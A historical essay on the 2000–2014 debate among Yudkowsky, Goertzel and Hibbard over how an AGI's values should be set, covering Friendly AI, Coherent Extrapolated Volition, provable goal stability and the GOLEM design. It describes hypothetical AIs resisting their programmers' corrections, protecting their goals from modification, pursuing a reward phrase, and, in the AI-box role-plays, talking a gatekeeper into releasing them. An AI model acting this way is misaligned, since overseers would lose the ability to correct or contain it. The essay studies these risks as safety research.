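# The dispute over whether an AGI's values should be taught or formally specified, 2000 to 2014

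## The people, the projects and three questions they disagreed about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a human can. Nobody built one between 2000 and 2014, but a small group of researchers and enthusiasts was already arguing about how such a machine should get its values, meaning whatever it would count as better or worse when choosing what to do. Some thought that people should teach it, much as they bring up a child. Others thought that its designers had to specify the goal precisely, or at least how the machine was to find it, before switching it on. The argument took place mostly on mailing lists, in blog posts and at small conferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard worked out the main positions.

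### Three men and two mailing lists

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute gave its purpose in its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was SIAI's name for an AGI designed so that its goals are good for humans and stay so as it rewrites itself. The institute at first meant to build one itself, and in 2001 it launched a programming language called Flare for this purpose, which it cancelled in 2003. According to the same chronology, Yudkowsky came to think sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. SIAI took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute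 (MIRI), in January 2013.

Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran an AI company in New York called Webmind Inc. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, described how his team had turned an incomplete mathematical design for "real AI" into a detailed software design and written much of the code. By then the company had run out of money, and it closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, wrote about what it is like to take a technology company bankrupt. He carried on with a new firm, Novamente LLC. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from about 2008, describes the firm as making intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds.

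Hibbard came to the subject from work on weather data at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he was the main author of software that turns meteorological measurements into three-dimensional animations. On his home page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, which is also a dated list of his writings, he puts his first publication on intelligent machines in February 2001. His book *Super-Intelligent Machines* followed in 2002. He was also the most political of the three. His list includes many letters to newspapers, and in 2006 he complained that SIAI's public conference, the Singularity Summit, ought to include somebody in favour of regulating AI.

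They met on SL4, a mailing list whose first message went out on 6 February 2000. The name is short for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he wanted a place for those who could. According to a participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, the list split off from the older Extropians list, and an important topic at the time was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. He also kept the discussion from returning to basics. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, with moderators who preferred advanced topics. A second list, called AGI, had an overlapping readership. Hibbard (2003) posted his attack on SIAI's design, *Critique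 of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, to both lists. Much of the record therefore consists of replies to replies, by people who assumed that their readers had followed the thread.

### How close they were

The three kept turning up in each other's projects. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a 2025 essay, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. He also recalls that on the same visit Yudkowsky showed him Flare, the language in which Yudkowsky meant to create AGI himself. Goertzel tells the story to show that Yudkowsky was contradicting himself, and he wrote it 25 years later in a polemic against Yudkowsky's latest book, so his account of the motives deserves some caution. The two certainly knew each other, since Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to *Artificial General Intelligence*,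 a book Goertzel edited a few years after the visit.

The two sides came closest to working together on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began in 2008. SIAI gave it a grant, and Novamente gave it a large body of software developed since 2001. Goertzel described the arrangement in an October 2010 blog post against SIAI's views, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also carried. By his account, he held the title of Director of Research at SIAI while it was helping to pay for OpenCog, but he directed no other research there, and talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. People on the SIAI side remembered his role as smaller than that. They said he had never drawn a salary and that the title had been a mistake by Tyler Emerson, the executive director who backed the project.

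Emerson left in early 2009, Michael Vassar took over, and SIAI decided that OpenCog no longer fell within its focus. Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 and stayed on as an adviser. Sources disagree on when he took the post. Timelines gives 2007, while Goertzel now places it in the "early aughts", which cannot be right if the post came with the funding of OpenCog.

Hibbard criticised SIAI for nearly a decade before he won its prize for the best AGI safety paper at a 2012 conference. He became one of its research associates that December.

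In order, the main exchanges and the documents behind them were these:

- **2000:** Yudkowsky visits Webmind.
- **February 2001:** Hibbard publishes "Super-intelligent Machines", which he describes as defining his basic position.
- **June 2001:** SIAI publishes its guidelines on Friendly AI and, a day later, version 1.0 of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **May 2003:** Hibbard posts his critique of the guidelines. SIAI answers, he replies, and a long discussion follows on SL4.
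- **May 2004:** Yudkowsky writes "Collective Volition", which he later renames "Coherent Extrapolated Volition".
- **December 2005:** Hibbard publishes a critique of it.
- **June 2006:** Hibbard replies to Yudkowsky's article on the risks of AI, which appears in print as a book chapter in 2008.
- **November and December 2008:** Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debate how fast an AI could improve itself.
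- **October 2010:** Goertzel publishes his post on SIAI's "Scary Idea", his name for the claim that building AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.
- **January 2012:** Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, argue by correspondence. Luke Muehlhauser had become SIAI's executive director two months earlier.
- **July 2012:** Muehlhauser and Hibbard hold a similar dialogue.
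- **September 2012:** Hibbard publishes "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column".
- **November 2014:** Hibbard gathers his work in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

### Five ideas the argument rests on

Supervised learning means fitting a rule to examples labelled with the right answer. A post office that wants a machine to read postcodes collects thousands of handwritten digits, has clerks write down which digit each one is, and has the program adjust its rule until its answers match the clerks'. The program must then classify handwritten digits that were not among the examples.

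A reinforcement learning system acts, receives a reward signal, and learns to increase that signal over time, without being given the right answers. A backgammon program might get +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing before the game ends, so it has to work out which of its moves deserve the credit. Hibbard thought that reasoning itself emerges from the need to solve this "credit assignment problem".

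A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Since outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs each number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the chance of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Take a delivery robot with two routes. The long one brings a late delivery for certain, worth 6. The short one brings a prompt delivery, worth 10, with probability 0.99, and a collision with a cyclist, worth −1000, with probability 0.01. The short route then comes to 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and the robot takes the long way round. If the designers forget about cyclists and that outcome counts as 0, the short route comes to 9.9 and the robot takes it. Nothing has malfunctioned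 in the second case. The robot is maximising the function it has, and a more capable robot would only do so more reliably.

Reward and utility are easy to confuse. A reward is a signal the agent receives while it runs, and the agent can come to pursue the signal itself. A utility function is what the agent uses to evaluate the outcomes it predicts.

Self-improvement occurs when a program makes a better version of itself. A modest kind has existed for decades. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and programmers can run an improved compiler on its own source code to get a faster compiler. The process soon stops, because the faster compiler is no better at inventing new improvements. An AGI that could do its designers' work might continue improving, because each version could be better at finding the next improvement.

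That possibility leads to the idea of a hard takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence through self-improvement. Suppose, as a toy model, that the first redesign takes a year and each new version works twice as fast as the last. The redesigns take 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, and the total never reaches two years. But if each redesign is also twice as hard as the one before, every one takes a year and progress is steady. In general, if speed grows by a factor *r* at each step and difficulty by a factor *c*, each step takes *c*/*r* times as long as the last, and the whole series fits into a finite time only if *c* is smaller than *r*. Nobody in the dispute could measure either factor. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues filled a book with their disagreement over the speed of takeoff.

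The speed matters for values because people need time to correct mistakes. If the rise takes decades, they can watch a badly taught machine misbehave and teach it again, but they probably can't if it takes a week. Hibbard records that during the 2003 discussion on SL4, Goertzel suggested that a key point was how differently the participants expected the singularity to unfold in time. They used "singularity" to mean the upheaval that would follow once machines passed human intelligence.

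### Why nobody could test the claims

Testing whether taught values hold up would have required a machine that could understand human values, and preferably one that could also rewrite itself. No program of the time came close. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. In 2001 Goertzel described the field as almost entirely devoted to highly specialised problems, with general intelligence still "the stuff of science fiction". Ten years later the system in the news was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The neural network that set off the deep learning boom won its image-recognition contest only in autumn 2012, when most of the exchanges were over.

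Neither side's projects resolved the disagreement. In the IEET post, Goertzel still described artificial toddlers and robot maids as things to build first and study afterwards. He thought his GOLEM design might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to run. He added that SIAI's researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

SIAI did run role-plays called "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. Timelines lists three, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper gave in each time. This is some evidence that a clever talker can get past a human guard. It has no bearing on what values a machine would acquire from its teachers, because Yudkowsky already had human values. So the two sides argued from evolution, child-rearing, mathematics and invented cases, and neither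 could produce a result that forced the other to concede.

### Source, form and grounds for trust

Describing the dispute as "taught or specified" combines three questions: where the content of the values comes from, in what form the machine holds it, and what would justify trusting it.

A household robot that should not wake the baby illustrates the three questions. The first is the rule's source. A programmer could write the rule, or the robot could learn it from the parents' reactions. The second is the rule's form. The robot might hold it as a line that an engineer can read, or as a tendency spread over thousands of learned connections, none of which is specifically about the baby. The third is why the parents might trust the robot. Somebody might have proved something about its design, it might have been quiet for six months, or an inspector might be able to order a recall. An answer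 to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a rule that the robot learned from the parents can still end up as a readable line.

For most of the period the three men stood roughly as follows.

| | Source of the content | Form in which the machine holds it | Grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | People, through a procedure that the designers specify in advance | An explicit top-level goal, which the machine preserves as it rewrites itself | Something close to a proof, before the machine runs |
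| Goertzel | People, through shared experience with the machine | Mostly implicit know-how that nobody can fully write down | Experiments with early AGIs and a theory built on them, without a guarantee |
| Hibbard (until 2012) | People, through their happiness, which the machine learns to recognise | The reward values that drive its learning | Public standards, and a government agency to enforce them |

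Surprisingly, all three have nearly the same answer in the source column. Yudkowsky did not want to write out human morality himself. In Hibbard's summary of the 2001 design, the AI learns the content of its own "supergoal", or highest goal, and works out what "friendliness" means from detailed knowledge of most human minds. The designers had to specify how it would do this.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel differ mainly in the other two columns, where the answer to one question does affect the answer to the other. Goertzel thought that people grasp values through empathy and remembered experience far more than through explicit statements, and that a machine would best learn them by interacting with people in real life. In the post at IEET he accepted that such a process does not readily lend itself to guarantees. SIAI was unwilling to give up guarantees. In 2009 it was still describing its task as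 solving the problems that come before "provably human-friendly powerful artificial intelligence", as Timelines quotes it. Anyone who insists on proof has a strong reason to want an explicit goal, since a proof has to be about something that can be stated.

Hibbard fits the slogan worst. He wanted a machine that learns, as Goertzel did, but his main complaint about SIAI's guidelines was that they were not rigorous enough. They left terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" for the programmers or the AI to interpret, and he expected the programmers to work for corporations and governments that would interpret them to suit themselves. He thought no property of the design could make the machine trustworthy while its builders answered to nobody. His views on the design changed more than his politics did. By May 2012 he was proposing utility functions defined over the agent's learned model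 of the world, which brought him considerably closer to Yudkowsky on the form of the design.

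## What it meant to specify an AI's goals

Yudkowsky put a good deal of effort into arguing against specifying an AI's goals as a list of rules, such as Asimov's laws of robotics, for a programmer to type in before switching the machine on. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complained that everybody had their own "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI and that nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He thought the designers had to specify both how the AI would find out what to aim at and how it would recover from the mistakes they would make in telling it. His two main attempts at this, in 2001 and 2004, differ quite a lot.

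### Instructions as evidence

The 2001 attempt began as a "small subpaper". In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that it had taken him eight months and had become more than twice as long as the rest of the paper it belonged to. Goertzel, who later opposed SIAI, wrote a blurb calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, explained the problem through imaginary conversations. A programmer tells a young AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that he meant something else, the AI replies that changing its goal would not help it make copies, and continues. In another version, the programmer has patched the AI so that its real goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain for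 maximum satisfaction. A better-designed AI accepts the correction, but only after it has turned the Midwest into copies of him, and only the last AI checks with him before it acts.

Yudkowsky traced the AI's refusal to its assumption that its goals are correct by definition. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue only two of them if it lets him, and all three if it stops him. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it stops him.

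Subgoals don't cause this trouble. A driver who takes the motorway because she expects it to be fastest will leave it when she hears of a traffic jam. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should hold its supergoals in a similar way, as hypotheses about something outside itself that it does not yet fully know. He called this external reference semantics. "Friendliness" would be the name of that external thing, the AI's current description of it would be a best guess, and whatever the programmers typed would be evidence about whether that guess was right.

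He worked through the arithmetic for one case. The AI thinks there is a 90% probability that some action X is Friendly. It also has a model of its programmers, who usually say so when something is Friendly, nearly always object when it is not, and occasionally make mistakes. The 100,000 possible worlds divide as follows.

| What the programmer types | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is not | Chance that X is Friendly |
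|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One remark from a programmer is almost enough to decide the question, even though the AI started with a strong opinion. If the programmers say nothing, their silence is slight evidence for X, because they are quicker to object than to approve.

The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, so the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choices, because it lowers every plan's score equally. But it does count against a plan that would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would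 then be less likely to find errors in the description.

The exact wording of the goal affects how an AI behaves. If the AI aims at "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains", it can replace the contents with something easier and count the goal as met. If it aims at a fixed description, it has no reason to do that, but it will resist its programmers' attempts to improve the description. Yudkowsky wanted it to aim at what the description approximates.

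He also saw how a programmer could build a fake version by attaching a number to each goal, letting certain events raise or lower it, and calling it a probability. The AI would then probably pursue the events that change the number, such as the typed words "You have been Friendly", and those events would have become correct by definition. The design therefore works only if the AI has a concept of something behind the typed words, which is hard to define precisely.

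### A missing zero

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each car to its destination at 40 mph. Suppose they have done this for 4,144 vehicles, and for vehicle 4,145 a tired programmer types 4 instead of 40.

If the instruction defines the goal, the AI drives the car at 4 mph. It may know that programmers make typing errors, but that knowledge doesn't change its goal. When the programmer notices the queue of traffic and types 40, the AI has a reason to resist the change, because a car doing 40 mph fails the goal of doing 4.

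If the AI treats the instruction as evidence, it has two explanations to compare. Either this car really should go at 4 mph, or it should go at 40 and somebody dropped a zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after so many identical instructions the AI gives this car a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exception, and that programmers drop a zero once in 200 instructions. The slip then gets a weight of 0.999 × 0.005, or about 0.005, and the exception gets 0.001 × 1. The slip is about five times as likely, which makes its probability roughly 83%. That is enough for the AI to suspect an error but not to be sure, and a quick question to the programmers would settle it.

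If the mistake is in the AI's own source code, say in the lines that determine how it weighs what programmers type, treating instructions as evidence no longer helps much, because the faulty lines do the weighing. Yudkowsky proposed causal validity semantics for such errors. The AI would regard its whole design, including its code, as the result of a causal chain that began with its makers' intentions, and would look for places where something else had interfered. He compared this to an AI that is typing "friendly" when a stray letter turns the word into "frqendly". The AI corrects the spelling unless it has a specific reason to prefer the new word. It would treat a programming bug, a bit flipped by radiation, or a goal system that its designers had thought out badly as the same kind of error.

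An AI that examines its origins will also ask why it trusts its programmers. Its reasoning is circular, because the programmers themselves told it that they were reliable. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity and thought it limited how far the AI could trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers overstate their confidence in everything, no assurance from them can raise its confidence above 99.8%. Catching them in a deliberate lie would be much worse, because they might also have lied about how to detect lies.

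Yudkowsky proposed a rule to stop such an AI from setting off on its own if it concluded that humans were unreliable. The rule was that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. If human thinking about goals is worthless, so is everything the AI derived from it, including any reason to set off on its own. The rule has an obvious gap, because the chain of causes runs back to the Big Bang, when nothing existed that could be valid. At some point, something valid must have come from something that wasn't. Yudkowsky discussed the gap at length, admitted to being "slightly shaky" on the solution, and called his overall conclusion very tentative.

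### What Hibbard found missing

To explain what "Friendliness" refers to, Yudkowsky divided a human being into three layers. The "panhuman" layer is the complex mental machinery that practically everybody shares. The "Gaussian" layer consists of traits that vary along a bell curve, such as levels of ability. The "personality" layer consists of the beliefs and ideas a particular person has picked up. He wanted the AI's morality to rest ultimately on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and to take nothing from its programmers' personalities, so that, ideally, any competent team would end up with the same AI.

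In May 2003 Hibbard complained that SIAI's guidelines left terms undefined, including "programmers' intentions", and he found no rigorous standards in the longer documents behind them either. He also objected that to apply the definition by layers, an AI would have to know most humans well enough to break their minds down into parts, which only a superintelligence could do. The AI would have to learn a great deal before reaching that point, and SIAI had left the values guiding that learning to the programmers.

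Yudkowsky had partly foreseen this in 2001, when he warned that a young AI's grasp of moral philosophy might still be "basically useless" when a hard takeoff first became possible.

He answered Hibbard within a day. Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, conceded the point about definitions, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He then set out what a finished theory would have to look like. It would describe everything, moral terms included, using only:

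- things that physically exist,
- the sensory information that reaches the AI,
- computations that the AI knows how to perform.

This standard is very demanding, as Hibbard's example of "programmers' intentions" shows. To meet it, the theory would have to specify which physical thing an intention is (presumably some pattern in a programmer's brain), which sensory data carry information about that pattern, and how to calculate the intention from the data. "Do what they meant" specifies none of these. Yudkowsky agreed it was "alarming" that he could not yet supply the full specification, and said he was working on it.

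He partly conceded the point about the period before superintelligence. He wrote that a young AI should not act in the real world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer told it, perhaps with the power to veto instructions. But he agreed that the theory would be incomplete until it specified how people were to teach the AI. His scheme therefore also included teaching, though he had not yet worked out how it would be done.

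Hibbard and Yudkowsky still disagreed about why the undefined terms were dangerous. Hibbard feared self-interested builders. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could give an AI whatever values they chose could also give it fair ones, and that the difficulty was ensuring the AI had the values its makers thought they had given it. He worried more about a well-meaning team getting a definition wrong than about a selfish team succeeding.

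Hibbard's rejoinder (2003), posted under the same subject line as *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued that keeping the young AI away from the world would not work for long. The AI could hardly learn what most humans have in common without access to large numbers of them. He also thought SIAI should be rigorous about giving the AI clear initial values, for which he proposed simple measures of human happiness, rather than about controlling how it reflected on its goals. He didn't think causal validity semantics belonged in a theory of safety, because any sufficiently intelligent brain would model the events that led to its creation and make value judgements about them.

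That last argument seems to miss Yudkowsky's aim. An AI that defines success as 4 mph can model the programmer's slip very well and judge whether it was good or bad, but it will judge by the 4 mph standard and conclude that the slip was lucky. Modelling an error and treating it as an error are different abilities, and Yudkowsky was trying to specify how the AI would treat it. Hibbard's objection to the undefined terms was much stronger, and Yudkowsky never really disputed it.

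### Asking what people would want

A year later Yudkowsky gave a new account of what the AI should aim at. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his "volition". A helpful person who knew where the diamond was would do more than hand Fred box A.

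Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Fred's diamond illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers cases where someone would have found a better way to get the same thing after a week's thought.

Yudkowsky illustrated being more the person one wishes to be with the example of Fred, who has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody, so the extrapolation would leave out the murder. Yudkowsky included growing up together because people change one another's minds, so the AI should not extrapolate each person as if they made their decisions alone.

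The extrapolation could easily fail to give a clear answer, so Yudkowsky named three things to measure, all of which he called ad hoc. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle grew too large, a young AI was supposed to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

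CEV was not a majority vote, since a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. It would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow, that would be a poor reason to make people eat it now but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Two days after writing these rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that most of them did not belong in the AI's starting procedure, because they might make it too hard for people to change that procedure later. He left both the rules and the correction in the published text.

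The starting procedure was meant to ask people, in effect, what they would want in its place. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a set of laws, or no AI at all. This was his main defence against his own mistakes. The programmers would not have to get morality right, or even the procedure exactly right, as long as it worked well enough to find a better one.

In CEV, Yudkowsky also made a sharper argument against lists. He supposed, as a simplification, that human values were a sum of 245 separate components. A designer who copied only the first ten would build an AI that gave no weight to the other 235. If the ten included safety and left out liberty, the AI would protect people from harm by taking away their freedom. He thought even this was optimistic, because designers usually proposed to copy moral slogans, which only make sense to somebody who already has the human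 emotions behind them.

It is less clear who should choose the procedure. Yudkowsky tried to answer by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI. Telling the terrorists to adopt his own morality would be useless, so he looked for advice they could accept and would want to give him. He concluded that each side would tell the other not to trust its present self and to include everybody in the extrapolation. This is a good argument for humility, but he acknowledged that it only works on people who already fear they may be wrong.

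He was less sure whether anyone should inspect the result before the AI acted on it, since a person from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it, including the abolition of slavery. He considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no, but left open whether to have one.

CEV does not meet the 2003 standard. The phrase "knew more" comes closest, since one can imagine replacing Fred's false belief about the boxes and recalculating his choice. But nobody knew how to write "were more the people we wished we were" as a computation on sensory data. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that the AI takes what it knows about Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. He thought it hopeless to write this as an ordinary computer program, and spoke instead of "choosing and teaching a generally intelligent AI to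 extrapolate volition". The AI would therefore have to learn even the procedure, which was supposed to be the specified part. He also considered the choice of a goal only one part of the problem, separate from keeping any goal stable while the AI rewrote itself, and warned that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

### What survived by 2006 and 2010

Yudkowsky kept CEV but very little of the 2001 design in *Creating Friendly AI*. In a June 2006 email exchange, Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in it. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except possibly a section that rederived a standard result about the value of information. He wrote that it "is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right", and he thought some of its criticisms of other people's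 methods still held.

The same message shows why he still took CEV seriously. People who teach an AI by labelling examples as good or bad might have labelled some differently if they had known more or thought faster, so even an AI that learned exactly what they meant would inherit their errors. Anyone who wants to teach values faces this problem too.

Goertzel's objection to CEV was mainly practical. In his 2010 IEET post he called it "incredibly infeasible", though a great idea for science fiction. He agreed with Yudkowsky that human values are complex, but he thought they were also fuzzy and constantly shifting. These traits are a bigger problem for a written list of values than for CEV, since Yudkowsky had tried to allow for moral change and contradictory wishes. The charge of infeasibility is harder to answer, because an AI that could predict what billions of people would want after long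 reflection would already have to be extremely capable. That raises Hibbard's question again of what values would guide the AI until then.

Goertzel suggested that his own alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, might be more realistic. The name suggests that it would combine people's existing wishes instead of extrapolating what they would want if they were wiser. If so, the AI would not need to simulate wiser versions of everybody, but Fred would be more likely to get box A. Goertzel wrote that his alternatives were neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalised.

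## Whether an AGI could be proved safe

Even a perfectly chosen goal would be useless if the AGI lost it while rewriting its own code. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, used the term "goal drift" for when a system's top-level goal changes as a side effect of many revisions to its code. Yudkowsky hoped to prevent this with mathematical proof, though he had a narrower proof in mind than many of his critics thought.

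### What the proof would cover

He expected the proof to cover only events inside "the highly deterministic environment of a CPU" (quoted in Goertzel 2010, *Chinese Parent Theorem*), not to show that the world would turn out well. The designers would try to prove, roughly, that the AI will try to maximise a certain function, given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this whole property, including the requirement to preserve it, whenever it modifies itself.

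An AI could satisfy the theorem and still do terrible harm. If engineers gave an AI the goal of keeping a town's water safe, and it wrongly believed that a certain chemical was harmless, it could poison the town even though the theorem held through every rewrite.

Like the AI with three supergoals, a powerful AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. This was a reply to the common objection that such an AI could rewrite any goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, gave the example of an insect-like alien that finds hard shells attractive and so has no wish to re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. Omohundro (2008) argued more generally that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An AI that means to keep its goal could still damage it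 by accident.

### Why testing seemed too weak

If each rewrite independently has a probability *p* of corrupting the goal, the goal survives *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if *p* is only 1 in 1,000, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites.

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Goal intact after 1,000 rewrites | After a million | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
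| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 37% |

Yudkowsky later spoke of a billion successive modifications to an AI. For a 99.9% chance that none of them failed, each could have at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure.

Testing can't establish that an AGI would fail in only one in a trillion rewrites of its own code. A system that fails once in 1,000 rewrites has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, so engineers need about 3,000 clean tests to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. They would need about three trillion clean tests to rule out a rate of one in a trillion. The tests would also have to resemble the rewrites that matter, and a system more intelligent than any the engineers had tested would write the later ones.

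Yudkowsky thought proof avoided this accumulation of risk. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints a message from September 2005 in which he wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, and that "there are no independent sources of failure". Suppose there is a 5% chance that the designers made a mistake in the axioms, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the goal has a 95% chance of surviving the first rewrite and the same chance of surviving a billion.

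Eliezer Yudkowsky took computer chip design as his model. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate results and have a machine verify the steps. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do both when rewriting its own code.

The argument depends heavily on the failure rate staying constant. If each version were half as likely as the last to damage its goal, starting from 1 in 1,000, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 1,000. So someone who expects goals to become more stable as a system becomes more capable has much less need for a proof. Nobody had data showing which assumption was right.

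### Goertzel's three objections

In his October 2010 post at IEET, Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. He first argued that a proof about an ideal computer applies to a real one only through physical laws, and that our understanding of those laws "seems to radically change from time to time". He added that no proof could rule out an alien race waiting to eat us once we reach an IQ of 333.

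The aliens are no problem for Yudkowsky's limited claim, which covered only what happens inside the processor. Revisions to physics aren't much of a problem either, as long as the processor keeps computing what its designers think it computes. But a superintelligent AI might find ways of affecting its hardware that its designers had never imagined, and a proof that assumes working hardware gives no protection against those.

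Goertzel also thought "friendliness" was too nebulous to turn into the precise goal that a proof needs. In March of the same year he had separated the problem of putting beneficialness into an AGI's goal system from the problem of making the AGI "steadfast", by which he meant that it pursues the same goals over a long period. A theorem about steadfastness can cover any precisely stated goal, but it doesn't help anyone state a good one. Yudkowsky was relying on something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition for that. MIRI conceded in 2013 that specifying friendliness seemed much harder than specifying security or ordinary safety, because it takes a lot of philosophy and humans are "notoriously bad at philosophy".

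His remaining objection seems to me the most serious of the three.

 

He suspected, from neuroscience and his own design work, that an intelligent system with limited computing power has to be fundamentally unpredictable to some degree.

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter partly answers this question by arguing that designers can prove some properties of a system without predicting everything it will do. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program does multiplication, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand. A civil engineer has to show that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons, but doesn't have to calculate the exact load at which it will collapse. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program's next move will be legal, even though nobody can predict which move it will be.

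This works for chess because the rules for legal moves are in a small, separate piece of code. Goertzel's objection would be much harder to answer if an AGI's goal were spread through the same unpredictable mechanisms as its skills, because there would be no separate part to prove anything about.

### GOLEM, or the Chinese parent

Goertzel had nevertheless sketched a design that kept the goal separate. He called it GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, and in 2010 he thought it closer to a "provably Friendly AI" than anything SIAI had made public. The March 2010 post describes a very similar design. When he explained the problem to a Chinese friend, she remarked that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. He realised that his design already had one. Its main parts were these:

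- **Goal Evaluator:** the "parent", separate from the rest of the system, which scores any possible future by how well it fulfils the goal.
- **Historical Repository:** a record of the system's past states and actions and of its environment.
- **Searcher:** a program that looks for better programs.
- **Predictor:** a program that estimates how likely a candidate program is to lead to a given future.
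- **Tester:** a fixed program that checks how well a candidate Predictor would have done on the records.
- **Metaprogram:** a fixed program that uses the other parts to choose the program that runs the system, and also to choose better Searchers and Predictors.

The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. Suppose the Searcher finds a faster program that would also disable the Goal Evaluator. The Predictor forecasts a future without a Goal Evaluator, the Goal Evaluator gives that future a low score, and the Metaprogram rejects the program.

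Goertzel thought he could very likely prove that such a system would keep its architecture, provided that the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and then turned to more practical matters. Those two assumptions look insufficient, because the Predictor also has to be accurate about programs unlike any in the records. If it fails to predict that a new program will disable the Goal Evaluator, the Metaprogram will install that program.

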